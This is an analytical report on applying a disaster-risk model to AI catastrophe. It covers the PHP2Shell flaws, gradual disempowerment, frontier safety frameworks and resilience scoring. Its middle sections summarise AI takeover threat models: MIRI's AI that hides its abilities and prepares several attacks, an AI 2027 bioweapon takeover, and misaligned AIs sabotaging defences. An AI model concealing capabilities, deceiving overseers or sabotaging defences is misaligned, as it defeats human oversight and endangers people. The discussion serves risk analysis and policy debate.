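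The flaws were about ten years old. In 2024 a developer paid by the Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw while fixing something else, but nobody could find a way to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes their drawbacks: one would have broken compatibility with older code, another could have given attackers a new way to overload servers, and a third required changes to thousands of add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong repair, so work stalled and restarted for months.

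The flaw became urgent on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to use it to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. AI helped the researchers find the flaws, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The maintainers then worked on a fix in secret and arranged for the biggest web hosts to get it before the public release, planned for 22 October.

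The news leaked on 20 October, and that evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The fixes came out a day early. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Some Japanese banks also went offline.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches. By 22 October the web security company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Two security companies announced successful attacks and then retracted the reports.

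SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* said there were still no reports of mass exploitation by the afternoon of 26 October. Attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers 35 times, but the researcher had deliberately made the servers easy targets. The auditing firm Trail of Bits said it had a much more reliable attack, which it had not released.

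Later coverage doesn't settle how much damage followed. A 4 November headline to Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new attack combining the flaws that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The finding of no mass exploitation therefore applies to late October and may not hold for the weeks after it.

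### The PHP case, stage by stage

The PHP case fits the model fairly well, although the evidence is better for some stages than for others.

| Stage | In the PHP case | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Organisations that rely on free, shared software can leave its upkeep to others | PHP's small budget and staff | That the freedom not to pay explains the small budget |
| Dynamic pressures | Few people could repair PHP's core, and they decided by consensus; AI tools later brought them many more reports | All three, and the first two as causes of the delay | That the extra reports slowed the repair |
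| Unsafe conditions | Most websites depended on one language, and many servers ran outdated versions | Both | How much damage a successful mass attack would have done |
| Hazard | The two flaws, and people who might use them to attack | The flaws and the attempted attacks | That AI made the attackers more dangerous |

In the earlier hospital example, a flaw in the hospital's own software counted towards its exposure or vulnerability. But the PHP flaws were at first part of the hazard, because website owners didn't know about them and had no fix to install. From 21 October owners knew about the flaws and had a fix, so leaving it uninstalled became an unsafe condition. Publishing a fix also increases the danger to anyone slow to install it, because attackers can study the change to work out what the flaw was.

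The surge in AI-assisted reports looks like an obvious dynamic pressure. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes an influx of security reports and proposed changes. By October, the number of proposed changes had nearly doubled in a year, while the number of contributors had not. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member has to read every report and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. Between July and October, more than 100 reports turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

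But the repair first stalled in 2024, so reports that arrived in 2026 can't have caused the original delay. They may have slowed the team near the end, though the Foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority from 11 August.

The evidence for the root cause is mixed. The Foundation depends on donations and grants, and has one full-time employee, its director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. It called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed both the security team's decision-making and its lack of resources. The Foundation had an interest in stressing the lack of money, since it was asking companies that use PHP to contribute. More money would not have changed the consensus rule. In 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, a better-funded team might still have dealt with clearer problems first.

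A grant from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the audit that led to the first signs of the flaw. The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the repair full time. So money clearly helped people find and repair the flaw, but it's less clear that a lack of money caused the two-year delay.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives two main reasons why the expected wave of attacks was "largely averted". The big web hosts received the patch early and the flaws mostly stayed secret, which reduced exposure. The flaws were also hard to exploit, which made the hazard smaller than people had feared. We can't tell from one event how much each reason contributed. Whittaker also warns that much of the web remained unpatched.

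Most of the emergency work in October acted on the end of the causal chain, by installing repairs and taking websites offline. Other changes relieved some pressure further back. The security team began moving from consensus to majority decisions. The Foundation had created a second security team in May and added people in July and September, although the September appointment was short-term and relied on a grant. The root cause changed least, because companies could still use PHP without paying for its upkeep.

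### When hazard and vulnerability share a cause

In a natural disaster, hazard and vulnerability mostly have separate causes. Land law did not create potato blight, for example, and debt does not cause earthquakes. Some causes contribute to both, such as deforestation, which can worsen floods and rural poverty. Wisner and colleagues admit that the model exaggerates the separation between hazards and society.

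With AI, these exceptions may be the norm, because the same cause can increase both hazard and vulnerability. Competition can push a developer to release a more capable model before testing it properly, which increases the hazard. It can also push the developer's customers to adopt the model before their rivals do, cut the staff who could work without it, and let the old procedures lapse, which makes them more vulnerable. This argument is inferred from incentives, but the PHP case includes a small documented example of a shared cause. Better AI tools helped people find ways to attack PHP and also gave its maintainers more work.

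A shared cause matters for estimating expected harm. Suppose that competition is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that exposure stays the same. If competition is weak, hazard and vulnerability each score 1, and if it is strong, they each score 3. The average of each is 2, so someone who estimates them separately and multiplies will get 4. But the average harm is (1 × 1 + 3 × 3) / 2, which is 5. In general:

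Average(Hazard × Vulnerability) = Average(Hazard) × Average(Vulnerability) + Covariance(Hazard, Vulnerability)

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If hazard and vulnerability have positive covariance, estimating them separately understates the harm, and anything that eases the competition reduces both.

The covariance could also be negative. Alarming new capabilities can frighten hospitals and banks into preparing, and competing AI companies also sell tools to defenders. OpenAI's programme helped to pay for the audit that exposed the PHP flaws, presumably in part because finding flaws advertises its models. Competition probably increases both hazard and vulnerability in some industries, but increases hazard while reducing vulnerability in others, so the sign has to be worked out case by case.

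### Vulnerability that AI itself creates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes that an AI catastrophe could happen through this kind of build-up. In this "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger may be fairly modest, and it need not involve AI. Most researchers instead have a "decisive" catastrophe in mind, in which a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation.

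The smaller disruptions include propaganda, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually treat these as ethical or social problems, separate from the risk of extinction. In 2023, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton did not consider the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru's worries "existentially serious", unlike his own. Kasirzadeh argues that enough of these problems together could become existentially serious, because a damaged democracy, a fragile economy and a distrustful public each make the others harder to repair.

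This resembles Liu and colleagues' slow collapse, but Kasirzadeh is more specific about AI as the cause of the weakening. AI would then appear on both sides of the pressure and release model, as a dynamic pressure that weakened institutions for years and possibly also as the hazard that finally struck them.

The hypothesis requires damage to accumulate faster than people repair it. A country that loses some public trust with each wave of fake videos, but regains it as people learn to check their sources, will not drift towards a threshold. The same is true of a power company that is hacked every year but improves its security each time. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to determine where the critical thresholds lie. Without some idea of where they are, it is difficult to tell a society approaching collapse from one with temporary problems.

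Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that needs no trigger. They observe that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions can prosper while responding less to what people want.

A firm that keeps slower human managers may lose business to competitors that replace them with AI. The changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend more on influencing the law, and a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Eventually people might lose the power to reverse these changes, even if no AI system ever tried to seize control.

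Kulveit and colleagues draw a parallel with states that live on oil revenue and can therefore neglect their citizens. Norway, however, has a great deal of oil and a government that answers to its voters, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Institutions that people secure early may therefore survive a fall in people's economic importance. It is much harder to know whether they would survive if nearly all human work lost its value, because no country has been through that.

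Gradual disempowerment fits the model less well than Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does. Growing dependence on AI looks like an unsafe condition, but no separate hazard event follows it. The dependence itself becomes the harm once people can no longer undo it. AI's ability to replace people is the dynamic pressure that creates this dependence, and one could also call it the hazard. Dividing the risk into hazard and vulnerability therefore gives little guidance about where to intervene, and it is more useful to ask which decisions people should continue to make themselves.

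### Testing root causes

The main criticism of the pressure and release model is that claims about root causes are hard to test and can explain any outcome. If attackers had taken over a million servers in October, an analyst could have blamed the underfunding of shared software. No such disaster had been reported by the end of the month, but the analyst could still say that underfunding had left those servers vulnerable and that their owners were lucky. The analyst may be right in both cases, but if the explanation fits every outcome, the fact that it fits past disasters is weak evidence for it.

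Root causes are also so broad that they apply to places that had no disaster. Many countries had powerful landlords in the 1840s, and most did not have a famine like Ireland's. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe because there are no past cases to compare. Analysts can trace any imagined catastrophe to profit if they distrust capitalism, or to regulation if they distrust governments.

Wisner and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that when several causes act at once, it is hard to separate the effects of different dynamic pressures and harder still to show how root causes produced those pressures. They reply that the model is for organising an investigation and doesn't supply its results. If investigators leave out distant causes because they are difficult to measure, they will keep recommending stronger walls to people who can't afford them. Wisner and colleagues also add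 a second, more detailed model, whose claims are easier to check because it follows how particular households gain or lose access to land, income and help before and after a hazard strikes.

Later researchers in the same tradition have tried to make claims about root causes easier to test. *Forensic Investigations of Disasters* (Oliver-Smith, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues, 2016) recommends comparing cases in which similar hazards led to different losses, and reconstructing the decisions that created the risk over time. Such comparisons are a better answer than calling the model only a framework, because they can produce evidence against a proposed cause.

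The PHP case would suit such a comparison because many other free software projects are about as old and as widely used, and some have rich corporate sponsors. An investigator could measure how long each project took to fix serious flaws after someone first noticed them, including flaws that nobody yet knew how to exploit. If the well-funded projects were much faster, underfunding would be a more convincing root cause of PHP's two-year delay. If they were just as slow, the consensus rule or the difficulty of changing old code would be a better explanation.

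## The case for concentrating on the hazard

Preparation helped against the PHP flaws, since a website was safe if its owner installed the fix quickly. But people who want AI safety work to concentrate on the hazard think no amount of preparation would be enough against the worst AI systems. They also argue that AI can be stopped at its source, that society may not have time to prepare, and that making one model safer protects everyone it could have harmed.

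### When preparation would not help

Even Liu and colleagues allow an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. One of their examples is a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable. Another is the end of a computer simulation in which humanity turns out to have been living. For such cases they put the word "existential" back in front of the hazard:

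Existential risk = Existential hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

One version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk equation divides by the ability to cope. They say that if people lose control of a strong AI, that ability may be zero, and the risk then becomes limitless.

That can't be literally true, since nobody can lose more than everything. The equation alone also gives no reason to prefer work on the hazard, because halving vulnerability reduces the result as much as halving the hazard does. The preference depends on whether anyone could halve society's vulnerability to an AI that had escaped control, and putting zero into the equation assumes that nobody could.

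Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend that assumption in their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the institute's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

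1. AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, surpassed every human player within three days.
2. An AI that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep pursuing a goal when something gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish already does this on the board, without any ill will towards its opponent.
3. Developers can train an AI to behave well, but they can't choose its underlying goal or check which goal it has ended up with.
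4. Resources help with almost any goal, and people who might switch the AI off, or build a rival to it, are an obstacle.
5. In a conflict, the AI would win.

The fifth step concerns vulnerability. MIRI pictures an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week they would do almost 200 years of thinking, and MIRI compares the resulting conflict to a modern army fighting an eleventh-century one. MIRI accepts that progress would be slower than thinking because experiments take time, but expects such an AI to rely on simulations and on very small machines or engineered microbes, which it could test quickly. MIRI also expects the AI to hide its abilities until it was ready and to prepare several attacks at once, only one of which would have to work.

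Suppose an AI has ten independent ways to take over, and society has an 80% chance of defeating each one. The chance of defeating all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Making one of the defences perfect raises this only to 13%. Even if society had a 95% chance of defeating each attack, its chance of surviving all ten would be about 60%. These figures assume that the attacks are independent and that a failed attack does not set the AI back.

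Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. Whoever trained the first human-level system would have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies of it, and those copies could overwhelm humanity if they worked together. If so, humanity's ability to cope could approach zero well before AI becomes superintelligent.

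### Whether a takeover depends on society's weaknesses

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that people can change how easy an AI takeover would be. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which a misaligned AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

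Buterin suggests that cleaner air could reduce transmission of an airborne disease 4-fold, immediate warning of infection 3-fold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce it 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so each case would lead to at most one new case on average, and the outbreak could not grow. The three factors are guesses, and achieving them would require filters and sensors in a large share of the world's buildings.

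Buterin adds three conditions. The AI must not already control the police and other security forces, it must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they have nothing to defend against. He is unusually optimistic about the second condition. He expects software developers to use AI to find nearly all the serious flaws in critical systems before release. People could resist persuasion by having an AI on their own devices that checks what others tell them.

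These defences could deter an attack even if they didn't guarantee survival. Buterin thinks an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a high probability of even partly failing. In the calculation with ten attacks, the AI lost nothing by failing, so it had no reason to be deterred.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a repost of the essay. He accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. But somebody has to build the defences, and he expects that by then the most capable AIs would all be misaligned and would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. He thinks a trustworthy rival six months behind would probably be too late, and that an AI on someone's phone can't protect them unless its developers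 know how to make it loyal.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, was more hopeful. He argued that a six-month lag may not matter much, because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. He also suggested that a company's staff could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defences and compare them with a list from human experts, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on what an omission meant. He pointed out that outsiders can already name governance reforms that OpenAI hasn't adopted, but they haven't agreed that the company is acting in bad faith.

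I think this exchange narrows the disagreement quite a lot.

Buterin's more ambitious defences need at least one advanced AI that people can trust, which alignment research aims to produce. Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and manual controls in power stations don't need such an AI, and people can install them before any superintelligence exists, but they would hardly be enough on their own against the adversary MIRI describes. How well society could cope also depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of the others, and nobody can yet measure that lead.

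The argument applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Even if nobody could recover from a takeover by a superintelligence, a hospital can recover from ransomware, and a government can contain many of the outbreaks that a terrorist might start with a model's help.

### Stopping the hazard at its source

Unlike earthquakes, which nobody can prevent, frontier models exist only because people decide to train them, and the training requires a huge number of specialised chips. MIRI wants governments to use this to create an "off switch" by identifying the developers, tracking the chips, restricting advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing on who could order a shutdown. MIRI then wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, and thinks that action by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. The off switch would also add to coping capacity,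 because it could help in smaller emergencies, such as AI systems that get stuck in a loop and clog the internet.

Smallpox is the best-known example of people eradicating a hazard. It killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and countries could then stop vaccinating. However, health workers got rid of the virus by making people less vulnerable to it, vaccinating each patient's contacts until the virus had nobody left to infect. Eradication also left the world less prepared, because most people alive today have never had the vaccine. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered from a company.

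The Montreal Protocol is a closer match. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Fairly few companies made them. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, and countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. Sunscreen and hats would have protected only the people who used them, and would not have protected crops.

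But refrigerators can work without CFCs, so manufacturers could sell a substitute. With AI, customers often pay for the ability that makes a model dangerous, such as skill at finding software flaws. Violations of the Montreal Protocol also leave evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Inspectors would instead have to detect a forbidden AI training run from its chips and electricity use.

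Open-weight models create a further difficulty because anyone can download and run them, and the developer can't recall the copies. As Nielsen recounts, Esvelt concluded from his experiment with an open model that releasing more capable models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the means to acquire pandemic agents. As training gets cheaper, control of the hazard also spreads beyond a few identifiable organisations. Governments can still stop a new model from being trained, or keep its weights from getting out, but they have little control over models already on thousands of computers.

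Restricting open models could make a terrorist attack less likely, but it could also make a takeover harder to resist if Buterin is right that defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo agrees with him on this. Buterin still favours slowing the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, but worries that armed forces would demand an exemption.

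### How much time there is

Replacing a hospital's machines takes years, and changing how countries pay for shared software may take decades. If AI becomes uncontrollable sooner than that, much of the work on vulnerability will come too late. In February 2025, MIRI was reluctant to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if such AI took two decades to arrive.

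Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, the date in Kokotajlo's scenario. In July 2025 he noted that the length of the tasks AI could complete on its own had recently been doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, in the mid-2030s AI could complete tasks that would take a person a whole career. Even on this slower schedule, a ten-year programme to rebuild hospital networks that started now might finish too late, around the end of 2036.

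Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that events will move much faster than human institutions can normally handle, but concludes from this that people should prepare in advance. Nielsen doubts that society can keep fixing problems as they appear, and points out that experts can miss a jump in capabilities even when it is close. For example, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert on explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

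Short timelines are a problem for work on the hazard too. MIRI thinks learning to align a superintelligence could take several generations of researchers. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, and the intensified smallpox campaign took ten years to reach the last natural case. A halt to training could in principle happen much faster, but rival governments would have to agree to it. By contrast, some vulnerabilities can be reduced quickly. A hospital can start keeping offline copies of its records within weeks, and many website owners installed the PHP fixes within days.

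Yudkowsky, commenting on the repost of Buterin's essay, doubted that societies prepare early enough for defences to keep up. He asked why nobody had prepared for AI-induced psychosis by building an AI to talk people out of it. He also noted that, even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The first example is a missing defence and the second is a failure to control a hazard, so together they are as discouraging for a worldwide halt as for Buterin's plans.

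The time argument is most convincing as a case for delay. Slowing the arrival of dangerous capabilities gives alignment researchers more time to work and hospitals more time to replace their machines. Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about much else, but both accept that defenders could do more if superintelligence took longer to arrive.

### One source and many targets

Like a safer chemical in the plant example, a model that refuses to write attack code protects everyone at once, including hospitals that have never heard of it. If thousands of hospitals have to protect themselves separately, the poorest will probably act last.

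This advantage shrinks if there are many sources of the hazard. If five developers can build an uncontrollable AI and four of them hold back, everyone is still exposed to the fifth. MIRI makes the same point about cautious projects, which can stop only their own work. By contrast, a hospital that protects itself gets some benefit whatever other hospitals do.

Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a partial reduction at the source might achieve little. Suppose a new technology lets ordinary people cause mass destruction, and some would use it even if it killed them. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. If that threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning six orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing people changes the outcome only when the threshold lies between the new number and the old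 one. That range covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the chance is about 5%, or 10% if the scale spans three orders of magnitude. Bostrom's own estimate is that halving the group would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

### Weak governance as a vulnerability

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. The physicists who discovered this could not keep it secret for long, and no government could confiscate all the glass.

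Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

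The danger can also come from people who don't want a catastrophe but fear that a rival will get ahead. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. An AI company is in a similar position if it thinks its next model could escape control but expects a rival to build one anyway.

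Bostrom finds only limited promise in giving up technologies or changing people's motives. That leaves much more effective policing within states and much stronger governance between them, and he calls the lack of each an "Achilles' heel" of the present world order. He therefore treats weak governance as a vulnerability, and Liu and colleagues likewise list the lack of effective global institutions as a passive vulnerability. But better governance would often work by reducing the hazard. Police who stop an attacker and a treaty that stops a training run both prevent harm before it reaches society.

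MIRI's proposed worldwide halt could therefore count as a success for either camp. By the definitions used here, the halt itself would reduce the hazard, because it would change which models exist. Governments' ability to agree on a halt is an earlier condition that shapes both hazard and vulnerability. The two camps can support the same treaty while disagreeing about how much to spend on filters and offline records in case it fails.

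Stronger governance has dangers of its own. To show what policing might require, Bostrom describes a society in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers watch whatever an AI flags as suspicious. He says little about the drawbacks because they are well known. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

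Buterin objects that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to ensure that the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned, and that it may then be tolerable for some weaker ones to be misaligned. People would still need defences against those weaker ones.

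## What AI risk assessments measure, and whether vulnerability can be measured

Both sides of the argument about AI catastrophe guess how well society's defences would work, when they need to measure it. Buterin guessed how far clean air and early warnings would slow an epidemic, and MIRI assumes that a superintelligence would get past any defence. Critics of hazard-centrism would expect this, since they think the field hardly studies defences. One way to check that claim is to examine the rules that companies and governments use to judge new AI models.

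### What triggers action

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's set of rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so anything they leave out may be missing from the laws too.

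Three of the most important company frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025). The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and developers can follow its safety chapter to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

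| Rules | What triggers action | Exposure | Society's defences and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could help make chemical or biological weapons, commit sabotage, or automate research | Part of the sabotage threshold | No required heading in risk reports |
| OpenAI | "High" or "critical" capability in a tracked area, such as biology and chemistry | No separate test | Considered when choosing which capabilities to track |
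| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels", for example in weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | No separate test | Only implicitly, through the harm a capability could add |
| EU code | Risk tiers that developers define at least partly by capabilities | Number of users is a factor to consider | Balance between attack and defence is a factor to consider |
| SB 53 | Capability thresholds that each large developer sets for itself | No separate test | Not assessed, though developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency office |

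In every row, the main trigger is something the model can do. OpenAI's "high" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" capability would open unprecedented ones. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) explains that a model with high capability needs safeguards before release, and one with critical capability also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rule depended on Astra's hacking ability, so it would have applied equally if every hospital in the world had kept perfect offline records.

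The response to a trigger can still include work on vulnerability. OpenAI wants models like Astra to help defenders find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. If a model could replace the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to one early.

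Exposure matters most in Anthropic's threshold for sabotage. A model reaches it only if it has some ability to act alone and deceive, and people also rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore reach the threshold at one company but not at another. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the conditions under which its reassurances about sabotage would also hold for later models. One was that no major government relied on a Claude model so heavily that the model could sway high-stakes decisions.

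Society's ability to cope is harder to find in AI risk assessments. Anthropic's risk reports have to cover the threats it considers, the evidence on what its models can do and tend to do, and its own safeguards. An analyst could discuss vaccine stocks or backup power under "any other considerations" that matter to the analysis, but doesn't have to. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the damage, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, but doesn't require developers to estimate how well a city would withstand the incident.

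OpenAI considers recovery earlier, when it decides which capabilities count as relevant risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Whether harm is irreversible depends partly on how well the victim has prepared, for instance by keeping offline records.

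Some academic work draws the boundary in the same place. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, partly to match the tests developers already run. In the case of weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of a weapons agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin also observes that risk management is less mature among organisations that build on or use frontier models.

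The critics are therefore broadly right about assessments written specifically for AI. Their criticism may apply less to risk management in general, because much of the work on vulnerability isn't labelled as AI safety. Britain keeps a national risk register, for example, and hospitals plan for power cuts. Nor would most people expect a company's framework for its own models to include a plan to protect hospitals.

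A count of research or spending would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one that separates work on the hazard from work on exposure and vulnerability. The nearest substitute is a 2023 review by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which found that evaluations of an AI system's effects on society were rare compared with tests of the system itself. The review did not cover spending, and anyone who tried to count that would have to decide whether a programme like OpenAI's PHP audits reduces a hazard or a vulnerability.

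### Following the harm into society

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that current methods don't adequately address risks to society, because assessors test selectively and often don't record their assumptions. They adapt a technique from the nuclear and space industries, in which engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and estimate how likely each sequence is.

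In this version, an assessor lists aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. The assessor then traces how each could cause harm that spreads through connected parts of society, and also works backwards from possible harms. Because there are few past cases, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the reasons. The assessor then combines the results in a report card.

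This method includes vulnerability in the calculation. If a cyberattack spreads from a power company to a hospital, for example, the assessor has to consider whether the hospital's generators would work. The method can't supply that information, so someone has to collect it, along with the thousands of similar facts that determine how a country would cope.

### Scoring a country's resilience

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, try to collect such facts systematically. They share Bernardi and colleagues' interest in what happens after a model leaves the laboratory, but want a standard set of measurements for a whole country. They sort these measurements, or indicators, into three groups:

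| Group | What it covers | Example for cyberattacks | Example for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that predispose a society to harm | Share of people who use the internet | Hospital beds per person |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding in the immediate aftermath | How quickly organisations install software repairs | Stockpiles of medicines |
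| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce risk over the longer term | Training future security staff | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |

The groups overlap somewhat. Hospital beds, for example, help a country respond to an attack, so they could also belong under coping capacity. Gandhi and colleagues considered avoiding the overlap by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but decided that this definition, though more precise, was too hard to measure. Their vulnerability group also includes the presence of terrorist groups and the availability of weapons materials, which are parts of the hazard under this report's definitions.

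A test of the framework on Australia used public data and gave no overall score. Some of the data conflicted. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia ranked fifth in the world for the capacity of its health system, yet it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Some of the measurements were also indirect. For example, the number of software developers with GitHub accounts, 1.8 million, stood in for the number of cybersecurity professionals.

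A more basic difficulty was that Gandhi and colleagues had no baseline for judging whether Australia was resilient enough. They hadn't defined an ideal level of resilience or collected comparable data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, and a badly prepared country can rank highly if the others are badly prepared too. Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of dangerous research, but it scored only 50% and had no requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

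More data from other countries would improve the rankings but would not show how much capacity is enough, because that depends on the hazard. An outbreak that put 0.1% of Australians in hospital at the same time would require 40% of the country's hospital beds, and most beds would already be occupied. If the outbreak put 1% in hospital, they would need four times as many beds as exist. A baseline for vulnerability therefore has to specify an event, and choosing that event requires a judgment about what AI models will be able to do.

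Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to adjust their safeguards by country, with stricter refusals where cyber resilience is low. This might help with crimes that people commit in their own country. But a criminal in a well-defended country can attack a hospital in a poorly defended one, and an infectious disease can cross borders. For hazards like these, a developer would have to set its safeguards for the most vulnerable country.

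The suggestion for governments seems more useful. Even without a baseline, the trial found specific things Australia could improve, including its medical stockpiles, DNA screening and the security of its government departments. A minister can see that 15% is a poor result without knowing the country's total resilience.

The framework leaves out loss of control, the hazard that worries MIRI most. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it, but found that nobody had defined it well enough to say what a prepared society would look like.

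### What 272 experts think

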